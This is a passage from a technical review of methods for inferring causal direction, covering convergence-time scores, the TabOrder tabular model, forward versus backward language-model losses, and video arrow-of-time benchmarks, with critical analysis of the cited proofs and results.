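In a repeat of the experiment with N = 10, the score gave the correct direction in all 100 runs after 3 iterations and 5.1 milliseconds. Adaptation speed took 33 iterations and 165.1 milliseconds to do the same. Li and colleagues prove that the score is biased, but it always gave the correct direction in their tasks.

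The bias matters more than this suggests. If both models fit the original data exactly, then

log p(b | a) − log p(a | b) = log p(b) − log p(a),

so S is just the change in the average of log p(b) − log p(a), where p refers to the original distribution. It depends on how common each value of A and of B is, and not on how A and B are related.

In the cities example, S can fail to pick a direction or pick the wrong one. If Country 1 is the original, half the cities are high and half are cold, so log p(a) and log p(t) are constants and S is zero for any new country, including Country 2. If the original is instead Country 2, where 20% of cities are high, and the new country has the same atmosphere but only 10% high cities, S is about −0.09, which wrongly indicates that temperature causes altitude. This happens because high cities, already rare, became rarer, so a city's altitude became easier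 to guess while its temperature stayed just as hard to predict.

The simulations drew the new distribution of the cause at random. A random distribution tends to make common values rarer, which raises the loss for predicting the cause, so the simulations were a favourable test. Li and colleagues also describe a version that compares the old and new conditional distributions directly. It gets both examples right but requires refitting the conditional distributions on the new data.

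### Convergence time without a shift

In *Causal Direction from Convergence Time*, Tamim (2026) trains two networks on a single data set, one to predict Y from X and the other to predict X from Y. Training stops when the mean squared error on held-out data falls below 0.05, and Tamim takes the direction that reaches this threshold in fewer steps as the causal one. The score is the number of steps for Y from X minus the number for X from Y, so a negative score means that X causes Y.

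Tamim compared how fast each direction is learned on simulated data in which X was the cause, using six combinations of network and optimiser with five random seeds for each combination.

| Relation | Correct out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Y = sin X + noise | 30 |
| Y = exp(X/2) + noise | 30 |
| Y = X³ + noise, both variables standardised | 26 |
| Y = X³ + noise, original units | 6 |
| Y = X² + noise | 30 |
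| Y = 2X + noise, all Gaussian | 0 |

The units matter because the error threshold is fixed. X³ has a variance of about 15, so getting the error below 0.05 requires explaining about 99.7% of the variance of Y but only 95% of the variance of X. The wrong direction therefore usually finished first in the original units. Tamim treats standardisation as mandatory.

Tamim calls the 0 out of 30 "indistinguishable from random", but random guesses would get about 15 right, and the chance of getting none is about one in a billion. The result is more likely due to ties. After standardisation, a linear Gaussian pair has the same joint distribution with X and Y exchanged, so neither direction should be learned faster. Tamim's plot for this case shows scores close to zero, with one of the 30 negative. Only a negative score counts as correct, so ties count as errors, and it would be more accurate to report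 this row as "no answer".

The results for X² are inconsistent. The table reports the correct direction 30 times out of 30, which Tamim attributes to the wrong reasons, but in another experiment the same kind of relation gave the wrong direction 10 times out of 10. According to Tamim, the network predicting X finishes within about 25 steps because it only has to learn to output zero. Zero is the best prediction because X is equally likely to be positive or negative, but its mean squared error is 1, far above the threshold. By the stated rule, that network should never finish, which would give the correct direction.

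Tamim also reports 96% accuracy on the 108 pairs of the CauseEffectPairs benchmark. This would be far above anything in Stienstra's comparison, and the methods in *Distinguishing Cause from Effect with Causal Velocity Models* (2025) range from 38% to 69%. There are several reasons to doubt the figure:

- The vast majority of pairs have a score near zero. Where one variable explains less than 95% of the other's variance in both directions, neither network can reach the threshold, so both run to the limit of 10,000 steps and tie.
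- Tamim states no rule for ties. If most pairs tie, an accuracy of 96% is possible only if most of the ties count as correct, whereas in the linear Gaussian test they counted as errors.
- Giving the most common answer for every pair would be right 72.2% of the time, so a default answer for ties could contribute a lot.
- Some of the 108 pairs include variables with several components, but the method is defined only for single numbers.

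### A lower error in the wrong direction

Tamim presents a proof that the causal direction always converges in fewer expected steps when Y = f(X) + noise, f is nonlinear and one-to-one, and both variables are standardised. The proof relies on three lemmas.

According to the first lemma, the residuals of the network predicting X stay correlated with Y unless the network is perfect, while the residuals of the network predicting Y become uncorrelated with X as that network approaches f. But as with the two dice, the best predictions in either direction leave residuals that are uncorrelated with the input, so the lemma only compares an imperfect network in one direction with a nearly perfect one in the other.

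The second lemma is the claim that the loss floor, the lowest mean squared error any network could reach, is higher for predicting X from Y than for predicting Y from X. The proof shows only that the floor for predicting X is below 1, the variance of X, and does not compare the two floors.

The claim is false. Let X be standard normal, let f be half the logistic function,

f(x) = 1 / (2(1 + e⁻ˣ)),

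and let the noise be +1/4 or −1/4 with equal probability. All of the lemma's conditions hold. Because f(X) lies between 0 and 1/2, Y is above 1/4 when the noise is positive and below 1/4 when it is negative. Anyone who sees Y can therefore work out the noise, subtract it and recover X exactly.

| | Predicting Y from X | Predicting X from Y |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the target | 0.073 | 1 |
| Lowest possible error | 0.0625 | 0 |
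| Lowest possible error after standardisation | about 0.85 | 0 |

The network predicting Y never reaches the threshold of 0.05, while a large enough network predicting X can, so the criterion would pick Y as the cause. Here, as in the halving series, predicting backwards is easier because the noise can be inferred from the result. The noise need not have exactly two values, since two narrow bell curves around ±1/4 would give almost the same numbers.

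When the threshold lies between the two networks' loss floors, only one network can reach it, so the method amounts to comparing regression errors. This may have happened in Tamim's most striking run. On X³, the network predicting Y reached the threshold after 161 steps, while the other levelled off just above 0.05 and had not reached it after 3,000. A slightly higher threshold could have removed most of that difference.

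### Imposing an order on the columns of a table

In *Learning Causal Orderings for In-Context Tabular Prediction*, Xu, Mameche and Vreeken (2026) compare accuracy under different causal assumptions within one network. Their model, TabOrder, is a transformer that fills in missing entries in tables. One part scores the columns and sorts them by score. The other part predicts each missing entry using only columns earlier in this order. Both parts train together on 100,000 simulated tables, solely to give the missing entries a high probability, without access to a correct causal order.

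After training, Xu and colleagues replaced the learned order with others. The correct causal order gave about the same loss as the learned one. Incorrect orders gave a much higher loss, which rose steadily with the number of causal arrows they contradicted.

This fits the idea that causal factorizations are easier to learn, but there are two other reasons for the pattern. TabOrder predicts each entry with a Gaussian distribution, and the noise in its training tables is additive and Gaussian, so the causal order suits the model's form. A model that could represent any conditional distribution would give a complete row the same probability in every order. The network had also trained with the orders it learned, which were mostly close to the causal ones, so it had little training on orders that contradicted many arrows. Training a new network for each imposed order would separate the effect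 of this uneven training from the effect of direction.

Xu and colleagues also prove a theorem about TabOrder's ability to increase its uncertainty about an entry when earlier columns are missing. For two variables, this ability favours the causal direction further if and only if the signal-to-noise ratio is higher for predicting the effect than for predicting the cause. After standardisation, this condition is equivalent to a lower loss floor in the causal direction. Tamim's second lemma claims that the floor is always lower in that direction, but the condition fails in the half-logistic example.

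The robustness test used a chain X → Y → Z, in which the model had to predict Y given X and Z. Changing the mechanism of Z in half the test rows sharply raised the errors of two standard methods, TabPFN and XGBoost, but TabOrder remained fairly accurate because it predicted Y from X alone. The noise in Y was small in this test, so ignoring Z reduced accuracy less than ignoring the noisy measurement did in the earlier worked example.

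On real tables, TabOrder filled in missing values best when at least 40% of entries were missing, but a method that does not restrict the order did better when few were missing.

The real dataset with the best-known causal structure contained measurements of 11 signalling molecules in human immune cells. TabOrder's order agreed with the accepted causal graph better than the other methods' orders did. Xu and colleagues then looked at cells treated with drugs that block particular molecules. Blocking two molecules late in the pathway changed the inferred order only locally, but blocking PKC, which affects many others, moved almost every molecule in the order and greatly reduced its agreement with the graph. Blocking a molecule can remove causal arrows but should not reverse the remaining ones, so a correct order should stay correct. The learned order therefore depends on the distribution of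 the data as well as on the causal graph.

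## Language models trained forwards and backwards

TabOrder's loss depended on the order in which it predicted the columns of a table. Text also has an order, and language models normally predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Researchers can reverse the training text and train an identical network to predict each token from the tokens after it. If the forward model has a lower loss, one of several possible explanations is that people tend to write about causes before effects.

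### Why perfect models would tie

The probability of a passage of n tokens splits equally well in both directions:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) P(x₂ | x₁) … P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

= P(xₙ) P(xₙ₋₁ | xₙ) … P(x₁ | x₂, …, xₙ).

A model's loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the total loss on a passage is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the whole passage. If a forward and a backward model both learned the true distribution, they would have the same total loss on every passage. An imperfect model's expected loss is the entropy of the text plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's distribution from the true one. The entropy is the same in both directions, so any gap between the two models' expected losses comes from a difference in how well they learned the distribution.

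The losses on single tokens can still differ greatly. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, give the example of the 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9, with every result written as two digits. A perfect model has these losses on "3 × 4 = 12", in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

| Digit | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.20 | 1.39 |
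| 1 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.91 |
| Total | 4.39 | 4.39 |

The forward model predicts two digits, each with nine possible values, and these determine the result. The backward model starts with the final 2, which is the last digit of 12 of the 81 products. Four of these products equal 12, each with a different second factor. The product and the second factor then determine the first factor.

The two directions tie only over whole passages. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, point out that for a question X and an answer Y,

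H(Y | X) − H(X | Y) = H(Y) − H(X),

where H is entropy. If answers vary more than questions, even a perfect model finds it harder to predict the answer from the question than the reverse. *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) estimates both conditional entropies for multiple-choice tests and reports that the direction with the lower one was usually more accurate.

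Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, proved that the equality between forward and backward losses extends to any fixed token order, and found that several earlier experiments had not met the conditions for it. For example, if a passage has no start marker, the forward model never predicts the first token and the backward model never predicts the last, so their losses cover different tokens and need not be equal.

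Claude Shannon knew in 1951 that the forward and backward entropies of text are equal. He asked people to guess the next or previous letter of a text. Papadopoulos and colleagues recount that guessing backwards seemed "subjectively much more difficult", but the scores were only slightly worse.

### Matched models in eleven languages

Papadopoulos and colleagues trained pairs of networks on text from the web. Both networks in a pair had the same design and training settings and received the same passages in the same order. The only difference was that the backward model read each passage's tokens in reverse, beginning with a start marker placed at the passage's end. The main models read passages of 256 tokens and trained on about 27 billion tokens. The gaps below show how much higher the backward model's loss was than the forward model's.

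| Parameters | French, forward loss | French, gap | English, forward loss | English, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | 4.525 | +0.15% | 4.599 | −0.33% |
| 13.7 million | 3.964 | +0.63% | 4.064 | +0.10% |
| 22.0 million | 3.683 | +1.49% | 3.799 | +0.11% |
| 55.6 million | 3.293 | +1.64% | 3.416 | +0.26% |
| 162 million | 2.979 | +2.07% | 3.081 | +0.49% |
| 405 million | 2.788 | +2.65% | 2.880 | +0.76% |

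In English, the largest backward model had a loss 0.022 nats per token higher than the forward one. Over a passage of 255 tokens, this adds up to 5.6 nats, so the forward model typically gives a passage about 270 times the probability that the backward model does. But model size affects loss much more than direction does. The French backward model with 405 million parameters had a lower loss than the forward model with 162 million.

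The 405-million-parameter Greek models were trained four times from different random starting weights to estimate how much of the gap between forward and backward loss could be chance. The forward loss was 2.802 ± 0.005 and the backward loss 2.871 ± 0.003, so the gap is far larger than the variation between runs. The English gaps at 13.7 and 22 million parameters are only about 0.004 nats, which could be chance. At 4.9 million parameters, the backward model did better by 0.015 nats, which is harder to attribute to chance. The smallest English GRUs and LSTMs, two older network designs, also did slightly better backwards, while the larger ones did better forwards.

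The gap also grew with the length of the passages, which ranged from 16 to 512 tokens. If a passage had only two tokens, the models would only need to learn how often each pair occurs, which is equally easy in either direction. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the gap depends on relations between distant parts of a text.

The forward model did better than the backward model in all eleven languages tested. With 405 million parameters and shorter training, the gap ranged from 0.61% in English to 2.4% in French and Greek. In German, Turkish, Finnish and Vietnamese, the gap was larger with 1.6 billion parameters than with 405 million. The languages included Tagalog, in which sentences usually start with the verb, and Arabic and Hebrew, which are written from right to left. Writing direction should make no difference, because the models still receive the words in reading order.

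The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, could have biased the comparison because it had learned its word pieces from forward text. The researchers therefore reversed the Greek and French text letter by letter, trained a new tokenizer on the result, and trained both models again. The model that read in the natural direction still had the lower loss, by about the same margin. Luo and colleagues object that a new tokenizer produces different token sequences, which breaks the conditions of the proof. This matters when comparing losses across tokenizers, but each comparison here is valid because the forward and backward models shared a tokenizer and read the same tokens.

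### Scientific text, mixed web text and code

Luo and colleagues trained 27 GPT-2 models on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, one for each combination of three sizes, three token orders (forward, backward and one fixed scrambled order) and three random starts. At every size, the forward models had slightly lower perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) than the backward models. Their average advantage across 9,413 test passages rose from 0.19 standard deviations of the per-passage difference at 124 million parameters to 0.67 at 774 million. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, the largest backward model still did better on about a quarter of the passages.

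The scrambled models did worse by more than two standard deviations at every size, although the lowest possible loss is the same for them too. Luo and colleagues trace this to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects a prediction. Attention in the forward and backward models favoured the nearest and most distant tokens. Neighbouring words stay together when a text is reversed but not when it is scrambled, so a preference for nearby tokens could help the backward models but not the scrambled ones.

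The backward models had higher loss, but training direction had no significant effect on scores on BrainBench, a test in which a model must tell a real neuroscience abstract from one with altered results. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) had already found higher perplexity but similar test scores in models trained on text reversed letter by letter, though without start markers.

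Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models*, report almost identical loss curves for the two directions in English, German, Korean and Arabic. They trained networks with the design of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. This result need not contradict the others, because a gap of 0.02 nats would be hard to see on a plot of the whole training run. They also say they trained the model on forward and reversed text simultaneously, so a single network apparently learned both tasks, which could have made the losses more similar.

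Their comparison of individual texts is more informative. More than half of the texts were easier to predict backwards than forwards. This tendency was stronger in books and academic papers than in Wikipedia and general web pages, while repetitive text such as software manuals was easier to predict forwards. Yu and colleagues think code is also easier forwards because its syntax and vocabulary are repetitive.

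They then trained the original Llama 2 further on different selections of a billion tokens. The model scored 46.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on the texts that were easiest backwards relative to forwards, 43.6% after training on random texts, and 41.4% after training on the texts that were easiest forwards relative to backwards. If a forward advantage were a sign of well-ordered causal explanation, one might expect the opposite ranking.

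Yin and colleagues trained the largest matched pair among these studies, with 7 billion parameters per model and 435 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code. The backward model, LEDOM, learned more slowly and finished with a higher training loss. Yin and colleagues attribute this to tokens being easier to predict, on average, from the text before them than from the text after them. But with perfect prediction, the average loss per token over a whole passage would be the same in both directions, because it equals the entropy of the passage divided by its length. The difference must therefore come from what the networks failed to learn.

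| Test | Forward model | LEDOM |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 67.1% | 62.4% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 57.3% | 39.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 16.8% | 1.7% |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 13.4% | 1.2% |

LEDOM had to produce its answers in reverse, writing the last line of a program before the first and the conclusion of a calculation before the steps. The low scores in the last two rows show how hard that is, but not how large the loss gap would be on existing code.

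Papadopoulos and colleagues list code and DNA among the kinds of data that still need testing. Testing DNA would need care because its two strands run in opposite directions and each determines the other. If a data set contains both strands of every sequence, reversing it and exchanging A with T and C with G gives back the same data set. The learning problem would then be the same for a forward and a backward model, regardless of the biology.

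### Why one direction could be harder to learn

Papadopoulos and colleagues first explain the gap with an operation that is easy to perform but hard to undo. They trained a forward and a backward model on strings that contain two primes p < q, both below 100,000, followed by their product. The 9,592 primes in this range form about 46 million pairs, so the entropy of a string is ln(46 million) ≈ 17.64 nats. The table shows the losses in nats.

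| Part of the string | Perfect forward | Trained forward | Perfect backward | Trained backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller prime p | 8.98 | 8.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Larger prime q | 8.67 | 8.67 | 0 | 8.41 |
| Product | 0 | 4.55 | 17.64 | 21.56 |
| Total | 17.64 | 22.2 | 17.64 | 30.0 |

(The paper's text gives the last total as 30.2, slightly more than its parts add up to.)

The forward model learned the primes perfectly but made some errors multiplying them. The backward model lost about 3.9 nats on the product because it was poor at distinguishing products of two such primes from other numbers. It lost another 8.4 nats on q because the product hardly helped it find the factors. Given q, it could compute p almost perfectly by division.

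Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguish between functions a network cannot represent and functions it could represent but struggles to learn. They suggest that factoring belongs to the first kind, because a network that factored large numbers would be an efficient factoring algorithm, and most experts believe that none exists for ordinary computers. This argument applies to very large primes, but a computer can factor the numbers in this experiment by trying all 9,592 primes, so the result only shows that this network did not learn to factor them.

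The strings list the product's last digit first, which also helped the forward model because carries in multiplication move from the last digit to the first. Part of the 7.8-nat gap may therefore come from this digit order.

Luo and colleagues criticise the experiment for reversing a logical operation instead of a token sequence. But as Papadopoulos and colleagues describe it, both models read the same strings in opposite orders and have the same minimum possible loss of 17.64 nats, so the comparison meets the main condition of the proof.

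Prime factors rarely come up in ordinary language, so the researchers also looked for a mechanism that could operate there. Each string in their second kind of data set contains a list of random bits x and a list y. Each bit of y is the sum of some bits of x, with 1 + 1 = 0. If each sum has only a few terms, the rule for computing y from x is *sparse*. The rule for recovering x from y is usually less sparse.

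For example, let both lists have 20 bits, with y₁ = x₁ and every later yᵢ = xᵢ + xᵢ₋₁. The forward rule has 39 terms in total. Solving for x gives xᵢ = y₁ + … + yᵢ, which has 210 terms across all 20 bits.

In the experiments, networks generally learned sparse rules more easily. The researchers also trained a forward and a backward model until both had almost mastered one rule, then changed a few of the rule's terms and trained the models for another 400 steps.

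| Terms changed | Forward loss | Backward loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.347 ± 0.009 | 0.353 ± 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.354 ± 0.007 | 0.371 ± 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.367 ± 0.014 | 0.387 ± 0.013 |

The forward model had the lower average loss each time, but with two changes the difference is within the margin of error.

Counting terms can exaggerate how hard the backward task is, because the backward model is also given the bits of x that it has already passed. In the 20-bit example it predicts x₂₀ first, which requires all of y. Each bit after that depends on only two terms, as in x₁₉ = y₂₀ + x₂₀, except the last, x₁, which equals y₁. This may be why the backward model in the experiment was missing a single bit for a long time.

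To explain why natural languages favour the forward direction, Papadopoulos and colleagues imagine that Alice wants to teach Bob a new language. Both predict forwards, and Bob can learn the new language only if its forward rules differ from those of his old one in only a few places. The languages that people manage to pass on will therefore tend to involve few changes to the forward rules and more changes to the backward rules, so an alien who predicts backwards would find them harder to learn. If an expression were easier to learn in reverse, speakers would benefit from reversing it.

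The argument is plausible, but the bit-string experiments test only the part about sparse rules, not whether languages evolve this way. The argument also doesn't involve causes and effects in the world. If it is right, text would be easier to predict forwards because people hear and read it forwards, even if they described events in random order.

### Does the network itself prefer a direction?

The design of transformers could also contribute to the gap. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, argues that the training objective, at least, favors neither direction. The minimum loss is the same for text and its reversal, even though the divergence between the two is large. In English, for example, the letter after a q is nearly always u, but the letter before a u is rarely q.

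The paper also predicts that matched forward and backward models will have indistinguishable learning curves, which contradicts the measured gaps. The proof is mistaken because it reverses both the text and the mask, the part of a transformer that hides the tokens it has yet to predict. With both reversed, the network still predicts each token from those that originally came before it, so the task has not changed. A real backward model has to learn different conditional probabilities, which can be harder to learn even if the minimum loss is the same.

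*Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) tests the network without the influence of language, using 40,000 pairs of random eight-character strings. Each string A is paired with one string B, but each B is paired with K different As. Predicting B from A therefore has one correct answer, while predicting A from B has K equally likely ones, so its minimum loss is log K. The table gives each network's loss above this minimum, in nats. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simpler network that predicts all eight characters at once.

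| K | Transformer, A → B | Transformer, B → A | MLP, A → B | MLP, B → A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 2.07 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 1.57 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

Sahasrabudhe attributes the transformer's larger gap to its architecture or training. But the transformer read from left to right in both tasks, so the experiment compares two mappings, not two reading directions. With K = 1, where the mappings are equally hard, there is no gap.

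With log K added back, the transformer's loss on B → A was almost constant, at 3.60, 3.68 and 3.65 nats. The gap comes from A → B, where the loss fell because the task became easier. With K = 5, the network has to memorise only 8,000 different answers for A → B, compared with 40,000 for B → A. The comparison with the MLP is also unfair. The MLP predicts each character separately, so it cannot represent a choice between five complete strings, and log K is not its true minimum. It also trained for more epochs at a higher learning rate.

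A GPT-2 model pretrained on ordinary text had almost no gap at K = 5. At K = 8, it was closer to the minimum on B → A than on A → B, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed bias in the architecture.

A later experiment reversed the ranking. In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) again gave each B several As, but added a short code that specified which A was correct, so both tasks had exactly one right answer.

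| K | Steps to learn A → B | Steps to learn B and code → A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,650 | 600 |
| 10 | 5,400 | 1,400 |
| 20 | 9,500 | 3,200 |
| 36 | 13,050 | 7,600 |

A → B, the easier task in the first experiment, now took 1.7 to 4.4 times as long. Sahasrabudhe suggests that the network can reuse what it learns about a B for all of its As, while for A → B it has to memorise every pair separately. Each result comes from a single random seed. The answers have six characters in the first task and four in the second, so their length may explain some of the difference. As with cause-effect pairs, learning speed depends on how the experimenter builds the task, and neither experiment shows that transformers generally learn one direction faster.

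### "A is B" and "B is A"

Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". A forward model trained on "Paris is the capital of France" learns to predict France after Paris, but this sentence doesn't train it to predict Paris after France.

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) reproduces the failure with made-up symbols. The training data contained every pair in the order a → b and half of them also as b → a. Standard training failed completely on the b → a pairs missing from the data. The proposed remedy is to also train on reversed text, keeping the words within each name in their original order.

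Yin and colleagues gave LEDOM the words "is the author of Harry Potter", and it correctly produced "J.K. Rowling". They say that reverse training resolves the failure. But a backward model trained on "J.K. Rowling is the author of Harry Potter" processes the book before the author, so it has been trained to make exactly this prediction. One would expect it to fail at the opposite task, naming the book after seeing only the author, which this single example doesn't test.

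The failure concerns word order rather than causal order, because being the capital of France neither causes nor results from being Paris. It also shows that two models with equal losses on the same sentences can differ in which questions they answer.

### What a loss gap says about causes

Reversing a text reverses the order of events, the grammar and the layout at once, so a loss gap alone isn't enough to tell which of these caused it. Comparing the gap across languages and kinds of text narrows down the cause somewhat.

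The gap between forward and backward loss for the 405-million-parameter models was 0.074 nats per token in French and 0.022 in English. Causes precede effects whichever language describes them, so unless the French web pages described very different events, most of the French gap must come from the language or from how people write it. Books also favoured forward prediction less than web pages did, even though novels and histories often tell events in order. But the gap grew with passage length, so spelling and local grammar are unlikely to explain all of it.

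Some directional differences come only from writing conventions. *Directionality of the Voynich Script* (2025) compares the two reading directions of an undeciphered medieval manuscript, using counts of short token sequences. One version adds 1 to every count to allow for unseen sequences. If such a model is fitted to and scored on the same text, the two directions can differ only where the text is cut, for example at the edges of words. A difference would show that beginnings and endings follow different patterns, whatever the manuscript is about.

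A more direct test of causal order would compare texts that describe the same events with the cause first ("The road was icy, so the car skidded") and with the effect first ("The car skidded because the road was icy"). If the forward advantage comes from the order of causes and effects, it should shrink or reverse in the effect-first texts. If it comes from grammar or from how people process language, it should be similar in both.

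Computational hardness is the best-demonstrated cause of a large gap, and the easier direction can also be the causal one. This was true of the prime data, where the program chose p and q first and computed the product from them. But if the program had written the product at the start of each string, the forward model would have had to factor it, and the backward model would have had the advantage, even though the program would still have computed the product from the primes. Inferring causal direction from a gap requires assuming that it is easier to compute effects from causes than causes from effects, and the halving series is a counterexample to that assumption.

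Forward and backward models can also have equal losses when one variable affects the other. Suppose one network of each kind trains on a long list of cities from Country 2 in the first table, each recorded as "high" or "low" and then "cold" or "warm". A perfect forward model has a loss of 0.72 bits on altitude and 0.72 on temperature. A perfect backward model has a loss of 0.90 bits on temperature and 0.54 on altitude. Both total 1.44 bits. Any reasonable network could learn four probabilities almost exactly, so the two networks would have about the same loss, although altitude affects temperature and not the reverse.

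Even where a gap between the forward and backward models comes from causal order, it reflects the text and how well this kind of network learns it in each direction. It doesn't show that the forward model represents the mechanism or could predict the result of an intervention.

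## What trained models reveal when tested for direction

The loss gap between forward and backward models is measured by comparing two training runs. Researchers have also tested how single trained models handle direction, for example by showing them a video backwards or asking them what an intervention would change. These tests can provide evidence about any of the three senses of "captured causal structure" (using only the target's causes, having internal parts that match mechanisms, and answering questions about interventions correctly), though some provide evidence about none of them.

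### Videos played backwards

Multimodal models are language models that also accept images or video. Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, first checked how much existing video tests depend on frame order. On eight sets of multiple-choice questions, shuffling or reversing the frames often lowered a leading open model's accuracy only slightly or not at all.

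They then built AoTBench (AoT for "arrow of time"), which has three tasks:

- Say whether a clip runs forwards or backwards. The 613 clips come from two collections, ReverseFilm and UCF101.
- Choose between the captions for the forward and the reversed version of a clip, or between the two versions given a caption.
- Answer 1,800 questions from existing tests, chosen because reversing the clip greatly changed the probabilities that three open models gave to the answer options.

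| Accuracy (%) | Direction, ReverseFilm | Direction, UCF101 | Choosing the caption | Selected questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4o | 52.8 | 54.0 | 69.5 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.4 | 52.8 | 58.9 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 50.0 | 51.6 | 62.3 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B with ArrowRL | 69.1 | 72.6 | 68.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.0 | 51.6 | 66.6 | 49.6 |
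| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with ArrowRL | 51.4 | 54.8 | 69.6 | 58.8 |

Nearly all the open models scored exactly 50.0% and 51.6% on the first task because they gave the same answer for every clip. The last column is unfair to Qwen2.5-VL-7B because the researchers used it and two other models to select the questions, dropping any that all three answered correctly.

ArrowRL is their remedy, based on reinforcement learning. The model generates eight answers to each training question and gets a reward for each:

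reward = similarity to the reference answer + 0.5 × (1 − similarity to the model's answer for the reversed clip).

The model described a reversed clip of a hand placing cheese on a board as someone picking cheese up. The answer "placing" differs more from that description than the vaguer "arranging" does, so it earns a higher reward. If the model's answer for the reversed clip is already close to the reference answer, direction evidently doesn't matter for that question, and the second term is dropped.

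Training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on AoTBench only when it included the second term. The average was 60.7% with the term and 55.6% without it, compared with 56.2% for the untrained model. On the first task, Qwen2-VL-7B gained about 20 points on each collection, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained only 1.4 and 3.2. Part of the improvement came from practice, because the training data included forward-or-backward questions about other UCF101 clips. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's combined score on Vinoground, a separate test of temporal understanding, rose from chance level (16.4%) to 27.2%, which is better evidence of a general effect.

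Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, compared how well models and people can tell whether a video is playing forward or backward. They took three-second clips from an earlier experiment with ten viewers and kept the 212 on which the viewers largely agreed, such as falling objects, explosions and people cutting things. Shown each clip in both directions, people were right 89.2% of the time, GPT-4.1 60.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.9% and GPT-5 56.1%. Guessing on this many clips would usually score between 45% and 55%. GPT-4.1 scored about the same with all 30 frames per second (60.6%), and GPT-5 did slightly worse with high reasoning effort (56.4%) than with low (57.8%).

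The selection of clips accounts for part of the gap. On all 360 original clips, which included back-and-forth motions, people misjudged 39% of the reversed clips and 9% of the forward ones, so they were right about 76% of the time. The models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so these scores don't show how well current models do.

People and most of the models erred towards answering "forward". GPT-4o answered "forward" for 87% of the clips. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) reports a similar bias in six of seven video models. When those models were wrong about a reversed clip, most of their answers fitted the original clip, about twice the share expected from random errors. Given a reversed time-lapse of construction work, which looks like a demolition, they answered that the building was "being constructed". In *ArrowGEV* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B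 still located events such as "opening a door" in reversed clips, where the door closes. On one task in *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026), a Qwen model identified the right content but not its direction about 55% of the time.

A model could produce this pattern by recognising the scene and giving the usual description of it. This shortcut causes few errors on ordinary videos, because almost all of them run forwards. Like relying on surgical ink, it fails when the conditions change.

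### Where the direction gets lost

A video-language model typically has an encoder, which turns frames into vectors, a projector, which compresses the vectors, and a language model, which receives the result. In *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked for the part that loses information about time direction. They froze several encoders and trained a small classifier on the output of each to tell forward clips from reversed ones. They trained the classifiers on clips from the Something-Something v2 dataset and tested them on Matta and colleagues' benchmark.

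| Encoder | How it processes frames | Accuracy of classifier |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA-H | Several together | 88.8% |
| InternVideo2, before training with text | Several together | 81.1% |
| InternVideo2, after training with text | Several together | 49.5% |
| Encoder of Qwen2.5-VL | Mostly one by one | 50.7% |
| DINOv2 | One by one | 50.0% |

A complete model built on InternVideo2 scored 50.0%, even after fine-tuning on the same clips. This was partly because its projector condenses the video into a fixed number of vectors without keeping the time steps separate. When Han and colleagues replaced the projector with a simple network that preserved every time step, and used the version of the encoder from before it was trained with text, accuracy rose to 95.1%. When they merged neighbouring time steps instead, accuracy was 91.8%, and it fell to 78.8% when they also cut the number of vectors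 to a quarter.

Training with text also affected the results. In the later version of InternVideo2, the classifier could still identify the direction from the middle layers, but its accuracy fell to chance by the final layer. More generally, an encoder's training affects how much its output changes when a clip is reversed. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) measures the similarity between an encoder's outputs for a clip and its reversal, with 1 meaning that reversal makes no difference. On Something-Something v2, the similarity was 0.41 for V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting internal representations of video; 0.62 for VideoMAEv2, which reconstructs pixels; and 0.85 for VideoPrism.

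The best complete model from Han and colleagues scored 98.1%, above the human score. Some of its training clips came from Moments in Time, which also supplied the benchmark's clips. But a version trained only on Something-Something v2 scored 95.1%, so the overlap can't explain most of the result.

Matta and colleagues concluded that the models lack built-in assumptions about causality and physical irreversibility. The later result suggests a more ordinary explanation for at least some of the models: the encoder registers the order of events, but later parts of the model discard it.

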